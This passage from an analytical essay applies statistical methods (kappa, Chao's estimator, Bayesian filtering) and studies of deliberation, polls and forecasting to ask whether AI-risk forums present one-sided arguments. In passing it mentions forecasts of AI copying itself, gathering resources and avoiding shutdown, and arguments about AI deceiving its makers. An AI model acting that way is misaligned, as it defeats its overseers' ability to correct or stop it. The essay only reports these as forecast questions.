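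Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In this example, two real coders who agreed on 85% of arguments would have a kappa of only about 0.17.

Coding errors also make a forum look more balanced than it is. If coders mistake the direction of a share e of arguments, and are equally likely to err on either side, the measured index is

measured B = (1 − 2e) × true B

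If coders misclassify 15% of the arguments on each side, a true index of 0.6 is measured as 0.42. Errors that favour one side would be worse, because they could move the index in either direction. Readers find arguments more convincing when they already agree with them, so a coder worried about AI might see an argument where a sceptical coder sees only an assertion. A study should use both worried and sceptical coders and report the index for each group.

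Language models could code far more posts, but they misread tone. When two researchers had GPT-5 extract claims about AI from posts on the social networks Bluesky and Truth Social, it sometimes took jokes and sarcasm literally and attributed the opposite view to the writer. LessWrong posts also contain deadpan humour, so people would still need to check a random sample.

Sample size matters less than the choice of unit. For n independent arguments, the standard error of the index B is the square root of (1 − B²)/n. With 400 arguments and a true index of 0.5, the measured value would usually fall within 0.09 of the true one. Arguments from the same post are not independent, so the real margin would be somewhat wider, but still much smaller than the differences that come from the choice of unit.

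### Weighting by strength

Counting arguments wrongly treats a careful argument and a slogan as equal. A weighted index would replace the counts P and C with the total strength of each side's arguments, but someone would have to judge that strength.

If the imaginary forum's members rate its 24 pro-risk arguments 6 out of 8 on average and its 16 anti-risk arguments 4, the totals are 144 and 64, for an index of 0.38. If a panel of outsiders rates the pro-risk arguments 4 on average and the anti-risk arguments 6, both totals are 96, for an index of 0. Neither group is a neutral judge, so a study would have to report both indexes.

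One could instead measure which arguments change minds. On Change My View, a Reddit forum, a user posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the user marks any reply that changed their view. Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, analysed 5.8 million replies there, about 1% of which had such a mark. Some kinds of argument were marked much more often than others. Replies that relied on causes and examples did well, while replies that questioned the relevance of somebody's point did badly.

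LessWrong has no such mark, only votes. Na and DeDeo found less consistent differences between kinds of argument when they looked at votes, which suggests votes are a rough guide to persuasion. Weighting by karma would also be circular, because the weights would reproduce any lean among the voters.

### Arguments that the sample missed

A sample of posts will miss some arguments, and it may miss more on one side than on the other. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they happen to catch. A common solution is an estimator that the statistician Anne Chao devised:

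estimated total = observed + f₁²/(2·f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of species, or arguments, that appear exactly once in the sample, and f₂ is the number that appear exactly twice. If many arguments appear once and few appear twice, the sample has probably missed many others. If nearly all of them appear several times, the sample is probably nearly complete.

The formula follows from a simple model. Suppose each argument appears λ times on average in a sample of a given size, and its appearances are independent. The chance of missing it is e^(−λ), the chance of seeing it once is λe^(−λ), and the chance of seeing it twice is λ²e^(−λ)/2. If λ is the same for all arguments, the expected number missed is f₁²/(2·f₂), with f₁ and f₂ at their expected values. If some arguments are more common than others, the expected number missed is larger than the formula gives. Real arguments vary widely in popularity,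 so the estimate is a lower bound.

Suppose a study finds 40 pro-risk arguments, of which 10 appear once and 10 twice, and 20 anti-risk arguments, of which 12 appear once and 4 twice.

| | Observed | Appear once | Appear twice | Estimated missing | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-risk | 40 | 10 | 10 | 100/20 = 5 | 45 |
| Anti-risk | 20 | 12 | 4 | 144/8 = 18 | 38 |

The observed index is 0.33 and the corrected one is 0.08. The apparent two-to-one imbalance is mostly a difference in how often people repeat themselves. The anti-risk arguments exist on the forum, but most are rare.

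Each total is a lower bound, but the true index could be higher or lower than the corrected one. It would be below zero if the sample missed many more anti-risk arguments than the formula suggests, and well above 0.08 if it missed many more pro-risk arguments.

The correction is also very sensitive to undetected duplicates. If six of the 12 anti-risk arguments that appear once are really three arguments, each worded in two ways, then the study has observed 17 anti-risk arguments, with six appearing once and seven twice. The estimated total falls from 38 to just under 20 and the corrected index rises to 0.39, so missing three matches among 60 arguments would have hidden a large imbalance.

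A popular thread can also distort the estimate. If 30 people repeat an argument because they have all just read the same post, their comments are not independent, so counting the threads in which an argument occurs would be safer than counting comments.

The formula only estimates how many arguments a larger sample of the same forum would contain. If moderators reject a certain kind of argument, or everyone who would make it has left, it won't appear no matter how many posts the researcher reads. To find these arguments, the researcher needs a source outside the forum.

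### What existing studies have counted

The team that collected the 901 posts did classify 884 of them, but by the type of risk they discussed. After reading a sample closely, they distinguished abstract risk, such as a superintelligence whose goals leave no room for people, from tangible risk, such as criminals using today's chatbots to write malware. They wrote 32 example sentences for each type, used a small language model to measure how similar each post was to the examples, and assigned the post to the type it resembled more.

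Three people also classified 40 of the posts by hand. Pairs of them agreed on about 80% of posts on average, with a kappa of 0.615, and the automatic method matched their consensus on 85%. Because many posts mixed the two types, the team preferred a sliding scale to two categories. The share of posts that leaned towards tangible risk rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% in the year after it. A smaller shift in the same direction followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

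The method cannot show which side a post is on. One example sentence for abstract risk described nanobots taking apart all matter on Earth to make paperclips. A post explaining why nanobots could never do this would use much the same vocabulary, so the method would probably put it in the same category. A shift towards tangible risk is therefore compatible with any balance of arguments for and against AI risk.

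Na and DeDeo covered far more of LessWrong, with 25,841 posts and 708,807 replies on all subjects, but they sorted arguments by style. They started with words that express certainty or doubt and looked for words and two-word phrases that tend to occur together on Change My View. They found six groups, which roughly matched arguments about relevance, definitions, logical proof, causes and examples, probability, and personal experience.

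The two forums had similar mixes of argument styles. Personal experience was the most common style on both, which is a little surprising for LessWrong, a site devoted to careful reasoning about probability. These results describe how LessWrong members argue, but not which positions they argue for. The study also shows that software can process the whole archive and remove irrelevant material, including some *Harry Potter* fan fiction.

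Of the three studies, only the podcast study counted the conclusions on each side. Koçak and colleagues used all but two of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently summarised each guest's views on AI and extracted the reasoning, and a third made the final decision at each step. This produced 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Of the 209 about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Excluding the neutral ones, the index is 0.10.

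Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. The researchers suggested that pessimists on the show may have felt they had to argue at greater length. The difference is small, and the study does not report it separately for existential risk, but it still affects the index. The corpus has 1,375 pessimistic and 1,184 optimistic classifications, which gives an index of 0.07. Weighting each classification by its side's average number of premises raises the index to about 0.11.

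The researchers then grouped the arguments on each side by causal story, which they call a mechanism. They found 32 pessimistic and 38 optimistic mechanisms for existential risk, so the optimists had a slightly larger number of distinct arguments even though the pessimists had drawn more conclusions. The catalogue also lists how many chains rely on each mechanism, so we can apply Chao's formula. Thirteen pessimistic mechanisms appear in one chain and five appear in two, while 16 optimistic mechanisms appear in one chain and six appear in two.

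| Podcast arguments on existential risk | Pessimistic | Optimistic | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 106 | 87 | 0.10 |
| Chains, added up across mechanisms | 115 | 101 | 0.06 |
| Distinct mechanisms | 32 | 38 | −0.09 |
| Distinct mechanisms, with the estimate for missing ones | 49 | 59 | −0.10 |

The most common pessimistic mechanism, in 14 chains from 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity. The next, in 11 chains, was that technology is advancing faster than people's ability to control it. On the optimistic side, 10 chains relied on the lack of a near-term path to superintelligence, 8 on the claim that the danger comes from human misuse and not from AI acting on its own, and 6 on the claim that AI, unlike animals, did not evolve a drive to dominate. The average pessimistic mechanism appeared in 3.6 chains and the average optimistic one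 in 2.7, so the pessimists repeated one another's arguments more.

The labels "pessimistic" and "optimistic" are not quite the same as pro-risk and anti-risk. One optimistic mechanism is that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a disease, because the AI might go on to do something interesting, but this is no reason to think extinction is less likely. One pessimistic mechanism is the common complaint that talk of an AI uprising distracts from present harms.

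The researchers grouped the mechanisms under five questions. Most of these doubtful cases fall under the last two, about whether AI will be humanity's protector or its successor and whether precaution is premature. The other three, about the speed of progress, control and misuse, have 20 pessimistic and 22 optimistic mechanisms, but 86 pessimistic and 62 optimistic chains. For these three questions, the index is −0.05 for distinct arguments and 0.16 for chains.

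These figures are all close enough to zero that I would call the podcast roughly balanced. The models grouped each side's arguments separately, so a difference of six mechanisms could easily come from dividing one side's arguments more finely. In the first round of grouping, both models proposed the same mechanism only about three quarters of the time. The two doctoral students found almost no errors in the later version of the extracted chains, but their task did not include checking which chains were pessimistic. The study also did not weight episodes by audience, so it does not measure exposures.

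### What to compare a forum with

Suppose a careful study of LessWrong found an index of 0.5 for mentions. An even split would be the right standard for judging that result only if the evidence on AI risk were itself evenly split. A researcher can avoid judging the evidence by testing whether the forum is more one-sided than another place where people discuss the same question.

The podcast is one candidate, provided the questions really are the same. Its own index varies enormously by topic:

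| Podcast topic | Pessimistic | Optimistic | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 89 | 11 | 0.78 |
| Concentration of corporate and state power | 101 | 25 | 0.60 |
| Alignment and control | 164 | 102 | 0.23 |
| Existential and extinction risk | 106 | 87 | 0.10 |
| Jobs | 36 | 66 | −0.29 |

LessWrong posts tagged "alignment" might look more pessimistic than the podcast's discussion of extinction because alignment is a gloomier topic. The choice of guests also affects how pessimistic the podcast looks. Industry figures were less likely than academics to be pessimistic, and people from the arts and media were more likely. Later episodes were slightly more pessimistic than earlier ones. If Fridman chooses guests for variety, his show will be more balanced than the opinions of the people who work on AI.

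Change My View would be a strange standard of comparison, since its rules require people to argue against the original post, so it should have plenty of counterarguments on any question, however weak the case for them. Social media has no such rule, but a researcher still has to choose whom to include. One analysis of AI discussion on X started with about 50 hand-picked accounts, followed their connections, and sorted roughly 740 accounts into five camps, from people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to people who think current methods will never produce it. Different starting accounts might have produced different camps.

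Comparing LessWrong with itself at different times avoids some of these problems. If the index for AI risk rose between 2020 and 2026 under the same coding rules, the forum's arguments would have become more one-sided, whatever the right balance is. But new evidence or a change in subject, like the one after ChatGPT's release, could have caused the rise.

Persuasive-arguments theory suggests a different comparison, between the forum's arguments and those that people outside the forum can think of. As in the choice-dilemma experiments, a researcher could ask participants to list arguments on both sides, giving 100 published AI researchers and 100 forum members the same time limit. Coders would then merge all the lists with the arguments from the forum's posts.

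If the outsiders listed many anti-risk arguments that appeared in neither the posts nor the members' lists, the forum would be missing arguments that no sample of its own posts could reveal. If the lists largely matched, there would be much less reason to worry about missing arguments, even if pro-risk posts greatly outnumbered the rest. The researchers who agreed to spend half an hour on this would probably be more interested in AI risk than their colleagues, so the lists would still lack some objections from people who find the subject silly.

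## What happens when the missing counterarguments are supplied

If hearing mostly one side has raised people's risk estimates, hearing the other side should lower them. In laboratory experiments, people's choices followed the balance of the arguments they heard. Political scientists have looked for the same effect in long discussions among voters, and a few researchers have supplied counterarguments on AI risk.

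### Voters who hear both sides

In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them briefing material that aims to be fair to each side, have them discuss the issue in small moderated groups, and then repeat the survey. Persuasive-arguments theory doesn't predict that these groups will polarize. Their members disagree from the start and the briefing covers both sides, so the arguments that are new to each person should point in both directions.

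*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) analysed transcripts of an online poll from January 2004, in which 264 Americans in 15 groups discussed Iraq, trade and the economy for five hours by voice chat. Participants answered nine questions on five-point scales before and after the discussions, and their answers did not consistently polarize. On average, a participant gave the same answer both times to 4.43 questions, moved towards an extreme on 2.40 and towards the midpoint on 2.17.

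Westwood also looked at what did change opinions. Coders identified statements that one participant addressed to another and scored how well the speaker justified them. On the four issues he tested, each justified argument from a more liberal participant was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction. Learning more facts about politics had no consistent effect. These results fit a theory in which people respond to reasons.

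Arguments from more conservative participants had much less effect. They were associated with shifts of only 0.06 to 0.10 points on three of the issues and had no detectable effect on the fourth. Westwood attributed this to the sample containing more people inclined to respond to liberal arguments. If a forum that leans towards high risk works the same way, matching every pro-risk argument with an anti-risk one would balance the number of arguments but not their effect.

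These estimates could be too large because the arguments weren't randomly assigned. Most people in a very conservative participant's group are more liberal than he is, and he has more room to move left than right. He would therefore tend to hear from liberals and drift left even if nobody persuaded him. Westwood's model accounted for how far people started from their group's median, but not on which side.

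Deliberative polls mix people who disagree, but the worry about the forums is that people mostly hear from those who agree with them. *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä, describes a Finnish experiment on discussion among like-minded people. They sorted people by whether they favoured or opposed immigration and randomly assigned them to discuss it with their own side or in mixed groups. Participants first received some basic facts, and facilitators enforced rules about listening and giving reasons. Opponents of immigration became more favourable to it, even in groups made up entirely of opponents.

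Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund followed this up in *Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?* (2019). They had like-minded people discuss the position of the Swedish language in Finland, some with a facilitator and rules and others without. Only the groups without a facilitator and rules polarized.

The rules may have brought out arguments that members already knew but would otherwise have kept to themselves. Most opponents of immigration can think of an argument for it. But a facilitator also makes it easier to disagree with the group, so reduced social pressure could also explain the result. In the immigration study, some participants may also have wanted to seem tolerant in front of researchers.

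LessWrong is somewhere between the two conditions. Its written norms resemble the facilitators' rules, and its regulars often try to state an opponent's case well, but nobody has the job of asking quiet sceptics what they think.

### A quick poll with and without counterarguments

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, mainly out of curiosity about which arguments for AI risk would persuade the public. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

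In the first round, each argument had a few counterarguments underneath. Of the 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. In the main round, which had 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

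If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen about once in 80 tries, and one as uneven as the main round's, roughly 100 to 75, about once in 14. The fall with counterarguments is therefore less likely to be a fluke than the rise without them, although it comes from far fewer people.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have affected the results. Seven in ten people changed their answer in the first round, compared with about a third in the main one. Counterarguments may explain the difference, but AI Impacts also found that answers changed much more when people used a slider than when they typed a number or pressed a button.

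The main round also included a control argument, which had the same introduction as the others but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling argument, but it ranked third from the bottom for raising risk estimates. They may have been rating how well it supported its own conclusion, which had nothing to do with extinction. Whatever the reason, their ratings were a poor guide to whether an argument had changed their minds about AI risk. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

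The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It cited expert estimates of the chance of disaster of up to about 5%. Respondents had started with a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%, so many of them learned that experts were less worried than they themselves were. Forum writers use the same argument to persuade people that the risk is high, and it may well do that for readers whose estimates start near zero.

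Reacting more strongly to counterarguments than to arguments was probably irrational in one respect. Most of the counterarguments on AI Impacts' public list attack a particular argument without giving any reason to think AI is safe. For example, one argument is that humans dominate other species because of their superior abilities, so a superior AI would dominate humans. A listed reply is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly come to dominate them. Someone who accepts the reply should ignore the argument and return to their original estimate of the risk. They should go below it only if that estimate already relied on the argument, which is possible because versions of it are common in films about robots.

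The counterarguments were not especially good, either. One forum reader called them consistently bad and suggested that the compilers hadn't been talking to good critics. He offered replacements, including the point that today's AI models learn a sophisticated understanding of human motives from human writing. If counterarguments that informed people find weak can reverse the direction of a shift, respondents may have taken their mere presence as a sign that the argument was in doubt. A reader of the group's blog proposed adding a response to each counterargument to cancel this effect, though this might give the advantage to the side with the last word.

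The poll shows that people who have thought little about AI risk are sensitive to whether they see one side or both. It is much weaker evidence about experienced forum members than about newcomers in their first week. AI Impacts recruited its respondents through an online platform, and each read a single argument. A LessWrong regular has read the argument about superior species many times, along with several replies, so another reading would probably change little.

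### A talk at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a public lecture by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents included both newcomers and people who knew the subject. Soares made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works on science education at Harvard, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

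Of the roughly 180 people who came to the event, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its developers went largely unimpeded. The researchers took the midpoint of each range, which gives a mean of 50.5% before and 56.9% after. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered theirs.

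| How much they had heard before | Number | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Mean shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

People who had heard the arguments before moved less, and none of the self-described experts moved up, though only two of them moved at all. This is the pattern to expect if new arguments cause the shift.

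The estimates from before the event fit the theory less well. Respondents who had heard a great deal about AI risk began with much the same estimates as those who had heard a little. If the arguments raise estimates, and people had mostly heard arguments for high risk, the well-informed should have started higher. Perhaps the well-informed had met good arguments on both sides. Or perhaps people who knew little and weren't worried stayed away because the book's title put them off. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and an hour with Soares may have made some people feel that they had known less than they thought.

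The event can't show what effect the counterarguments had, because nobody heard the talk without them. The hour was also unbalanced, since one speaker was there to make the case for high risk and could answer each objection, while no sceptic of similar standing sat next to him. It does show that estimates can rise, at least in a self-selected audience, when people hear counterarguments in a discussion built around the case for high risk, as many forum threads are. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

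Kestin and Soares acknowledged that people who have just heard a talk may feel pressure to give the answer it favoured. Soares was also the speaker whose persuasiveness the survey measured, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the survey.

### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most thorough attempt to expose people to opposing arguments on AI risk. In 2022 it held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with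 the case for AI risk, or that the specialists had talked too much to people who agreed with them.

The institute designed a second study partly to test those suspicions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports on 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics" who worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants included AI safety researchers and others who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study and is a major funder of AI safety work, recommended many of them.

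Before the discussions, the sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and other material on the risk. The two sides argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists who worked on the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

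All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as only extinction or a collapse in population or output that lasted at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

In log-odds, the gap between the medians narrowed from about 5.8 to 5.3. If each argument shifted a person by 0.5, as in the three-member example, closing the original gap would take nearly 12 arguments in one direction.

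Even this small convergence owed little to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability to outcomes in which AI takes over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the last gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

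Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had failed to understand each other. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. For example, the sceptics and the concerned participants gave nearly the same account of the sceptics' case, which was that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The researchers noted that people can summarise an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants on each side still felt misunderstood.

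The disagreement also was not mainly about what would happen in the next few years. Participants proposed short-term questions whose answers might change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

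The two sides were much closer in their long-run forecasts. The concerned participants gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including mass death and very low well-being. The median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned side and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly. The concerned participants reasoned from what usually happens when a more intelligent species arrives, and they were more willing to trust arguments with several steps.

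### What the stalemate means for the theory

Persuasive-arguments theory seems to predict a different result. Vinokur and Burnstein found that opposed camps of students moved much closer together after hearing each other's arguments. Here, the camps hardly moved in eight weeks.

Persuasive-arguments theory can be partly defended because the arguments may not have been new to the sceptics, who had just spent four months in a tournament about the same risks. If they had heard nearly everything before, another 80 hours would add little.

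But this defence creates a problem for the claim about the forums. If the sceptics already knew the arguments for high risk and still put the risk at 0.1%, then what people have heard does not explain why they differ so much. The rest of the explanation has to come from how valid each side finds the arguments. The theory allows for this, but it doesn't explain why the same argument convinces a safety researcher but not a superforecaster.

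The concerned side heard arguments against high risk from intelligent, well-prepared opponents for weeks, and their median was still 20%. That would be hard to explain if safety researchers were worried only because they had never met a good sceptic.

One-sided exposure may still have an effect, because an argument may matter most when people first form a view. A researcher who spent five years building on the assumption that AI will pursue its own goals will judge a new objection partly by how well it fits everything else he believes. Giving him the counterarguments at that point tests whether the imbalance is easy to undo, not whether it shaped his opinion. Testing whether it did would require people with no settled view, half of whom would read the arguments in a balanced order from the start.

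The choice of participants limits the evidence too. The institute picked people because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm views are probably harder to persuade. Some forum readers made this point about the sceptics in particular. Others replied that the 2022 tournament had used a much less selective group of superforecasters, whose views had not shifted either.

Scholars in other fields who have tried to settle disputes with their opponents report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those asked said that either side had changed its beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave an answer that the researchers classed as complicated. These results make the AI forecasters' failure to agree less surprising, especially since adversarial collaborations usually produce new data, while the forecasters had little to go on except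 arguments and a few weeks of news.

The study also produced some evidence for social influence. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers thought participants were more likely to treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new information than to defer to the peer, according to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for forum readers. An argument that fails when a superforecaster makes it might succeed if a respected safety researcher endorsed it.

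### Paying people to find the arguments

Some funders have offered money for arguments that would change their minds. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million. Its staff estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe from loss of control of AI if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, arrived by 2070. They offered $500,000 for analysis that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35%.

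The offer was open to both sides, but sceptics needed a slightly smaller shift. Moving the estimate from 15% to 7% takes a change of about 0.85 in log-odds, while moving it to 35% takes 1.12. The contest never produced a result because FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version in 2023, the AI Worldviews Contest, with $225,000 in prizes. It asked when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Six essays won:

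- Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI soon.
- Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outrun its alignment.
- David Wheaton put the chance that AI systems will deceive their makers by default at under 1%.
- Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk from historical comparisons and got a low figure.
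- Michael Cohen argued that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe.
- Alex Bates argued that uncertainty about each step in the case for catastrophe makes a low-risk world more likely than the usual single estimate suggests.

All six winning essays argued for lower risk or later AGI. This could happen if the judges already knew the best arguments for high risk and found the opposing ones more novel. It could also happen if the sceptical essays were better that year, or if writers worried about AI risk assumed that an equally worried funder didn't need persuading. The essay on interest rates had appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum two months before the contest opened, so at least one of the winning arguments was already circulating without a prize.

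An essay could win the contest without changing anyone's estimate, for example by clarifying a concept or identifying a point that the disagreement depended on. Open Philanthropy warned that the judges did not endorse every argument or conclusion in the winning essays, and no judge seems to have published estimates from before and after reading them. To learn whether the essays supplied arguments the judges had been missing, the organisers would have needed to collect those estimates and ask which arguments each judge already knew.

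## When a one-sided set of arguments misleads a careful reasoner

Suppose a careful study found that LessWrong members see four arguments that AI is dangerous for every argument that it isn't. Worried members could accept the figure and see nothing wrong, because a true claim should have more good arguments in its favour than a false one. Sceptics could accept it too, and conclude that members look for and share arguments they already like. So to judge whether the forum has misled them, readers also need some idea of how the arguments got there.

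### Truth or selection

Both explanations came up in a LessWrong comment thread. One member said the site had far more arguments that alignment is hard than that it is easy, and thought this was a sign of a selection effect. Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that the site might be selecting good arguments, and the good ones might point that way. Arguments that the Earth is round are also easier to find than arguments that it is flat, and this doesn't show bias.

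Bensinger has a strong case in terms of probability. An argument is evidence for a claim if people are more likely to come across it when the claim is true than when it is false. If AI is very dangerous, honest researchers should find more and better reasons to worry than reasons for calm. If voting and moderation remove confused arguments from both sides by the same standard, the remaining arguments are a better guide than the original set.

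Another commenter added that people who have examined the arguments can ignore general facts about who disagrees with them, because those facts are only clues to whether the arguments are good, which they have already checked. This seems right about the arguments they have read, but it doesn't apply to arguments they haven't.

The best case for selection came from an informal discussion among members of a forecasting team. They observed that Christian apologists, Marxists and libertarians all sincerely feel they are winning the debate, because their own side has answered every common objection somewhere the critics haven't looked. Full-time apologists far outnumber full-time critics of Christianity, so even a fair-minded reader will find more material on the apologists' side. But the forecasters also pointed out that defenders of evolution, who were right, had built a similar stock of replies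 to creationists. If people with true views and people with false views feel they are winning about equally often, the feeling is hardly evidence that a view is true.

One reply was that unequal effort matters less as a subject gets older. Suppose each side has 40 arguments to discover, and pro-risk writers do ten times as much work as sceptics. Early on, the pro-risk writers might have found 25 arguments and the sceptics four. Once each side had done 30 times as much work as that, the pro-risk writers would have found all 40 and the sceptics 38. A reader could then judge the arguments without worrying about who had looked harder.

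Whether a one-sided set of arguments misleads a careful reasoner depends on whether people have nearly run out of new arguments. They probably haven't, since about two in five of the distinct arguments on each side in the podcast study appeared only once.

The comparison with the flat Earth also has a weakness, which the first member raised. There is overwhelming physical evidence that the Earth is round, and nothing like it for an AI catastrophe. Another difference is that creationists have argued their case energetically for generations, so when their arguments still look bad, a reader can be fairly sure that nobody has overlooked a good one. Sceptics of AI risk have mostly worked on other things, so an imbalance of arguments against them is weaker evidence that they are wrong.

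### Three heads out of ten

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, explained why the source of an argument matters even when everything in it is true. He imagined a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Given this report, the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

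| The speaker's rule | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Choose three flips in advance and report them, heads or tails | 89% |
| Report three heads if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head and no tails | 6% |

Under the last rule, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails, so a report that mentions only heads is strong evidence that the coin favours tails.

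Evidence is filtered when it reaches a person through a process that is more likely to pass on one side than the other. Yudkowsky concluded that a listener should update both on the statement and on the fact that a speaker with a particular rule for choosing what to say made it. For a LessWrong reader, the evidence is that an argument exists and that the forum's writers, moderators and voters brought it to the front page.

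The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* also warns against using this idea to dismiss unwelcome arguments. People irritated by an argument usually know the subject and their own side's best points, so an opponent's selectiveness gives them no reason to think their side has points they haven't heard. But people hearing about a subject for the first time, and only from one side, should be careful.

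By this standard, a newcomer to LessWrong has more reason to worry about the forum's one-sided selection of arguments than a veteran who has read widely elsewhere. A sceptic who has followed the debate for ten years can't use that selection as an excuse to ignore a new pro-risk argument.

### What eight arguments to two are worth

Suppose each argument found by an unbiased search has a 60% chance of being pro-risk if the risk is high and a 40% chance if it is low. The arguments are independent and equally strong. A reader who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high sees eight pro-risk arguments and two anti-risk ones.

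With no filter, each pro-risk argument is 1.5 times as likely if the risk is high, and each anti-risk argument is 1.5 times as likely if it is low. Two of the pro-risk arguments cancel the two anti-risk ones, which leaves six. The likelihood ratio, the number by which the reader should multiply the odds, is

1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4

The odds go from 1 to 9 to about 11.4 to 9, which is an estimate of 56%.

Now suppose the forum passes on every pro-risk argument but only half of the anti-risk ones, and the reader knows this. If the risk is high, the forum passes on 0.6 pro-risk and 0.2 anti-risk arguments for each one found, so 75% of what readers see is pro-risk. If the risk is low, it passes on 0.4 and 0.3, and 57% is pro-risk. The likelihood ratio is then

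(0.75/0.571)⁸ × (0.25/0.429)² ≈ 3.0

The estimate becomes 25%. The reader should still raise it, and by a good deal, but much less than without a filter.

Counting the two anti-risk arguments twice to correct for the filter gives a likelihood ratio of about 5 and an estimate of 36%, which is too high. This correction assumes the forum held back exactly two arguments, but a reader who has seen ten should expect it to have held back 2.5 if the risk is high and 4.3 if it is low.

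The estimate is very sensitive to the strength of the filter:

| Share of anti-risk arguments passed on | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.4 | 56% |
| Half | 3.0 | 25% |
| A quarter | 1.02 | 10% |
| A tenth | 0.42 | 4% |

A reader who sees eight pro-risk arguments and two anti-risk ones has learned almost nothing if the forum shows every pro-risk argument but only a quarter of the anti-risk ones. If it shows only a tenth of the anti-risk arguments, the reader should become less worried. Nearly all the arguments shown would then be pro-risk whatever the truth, so the two anti-risk arguments that got through suggest that there are many more.

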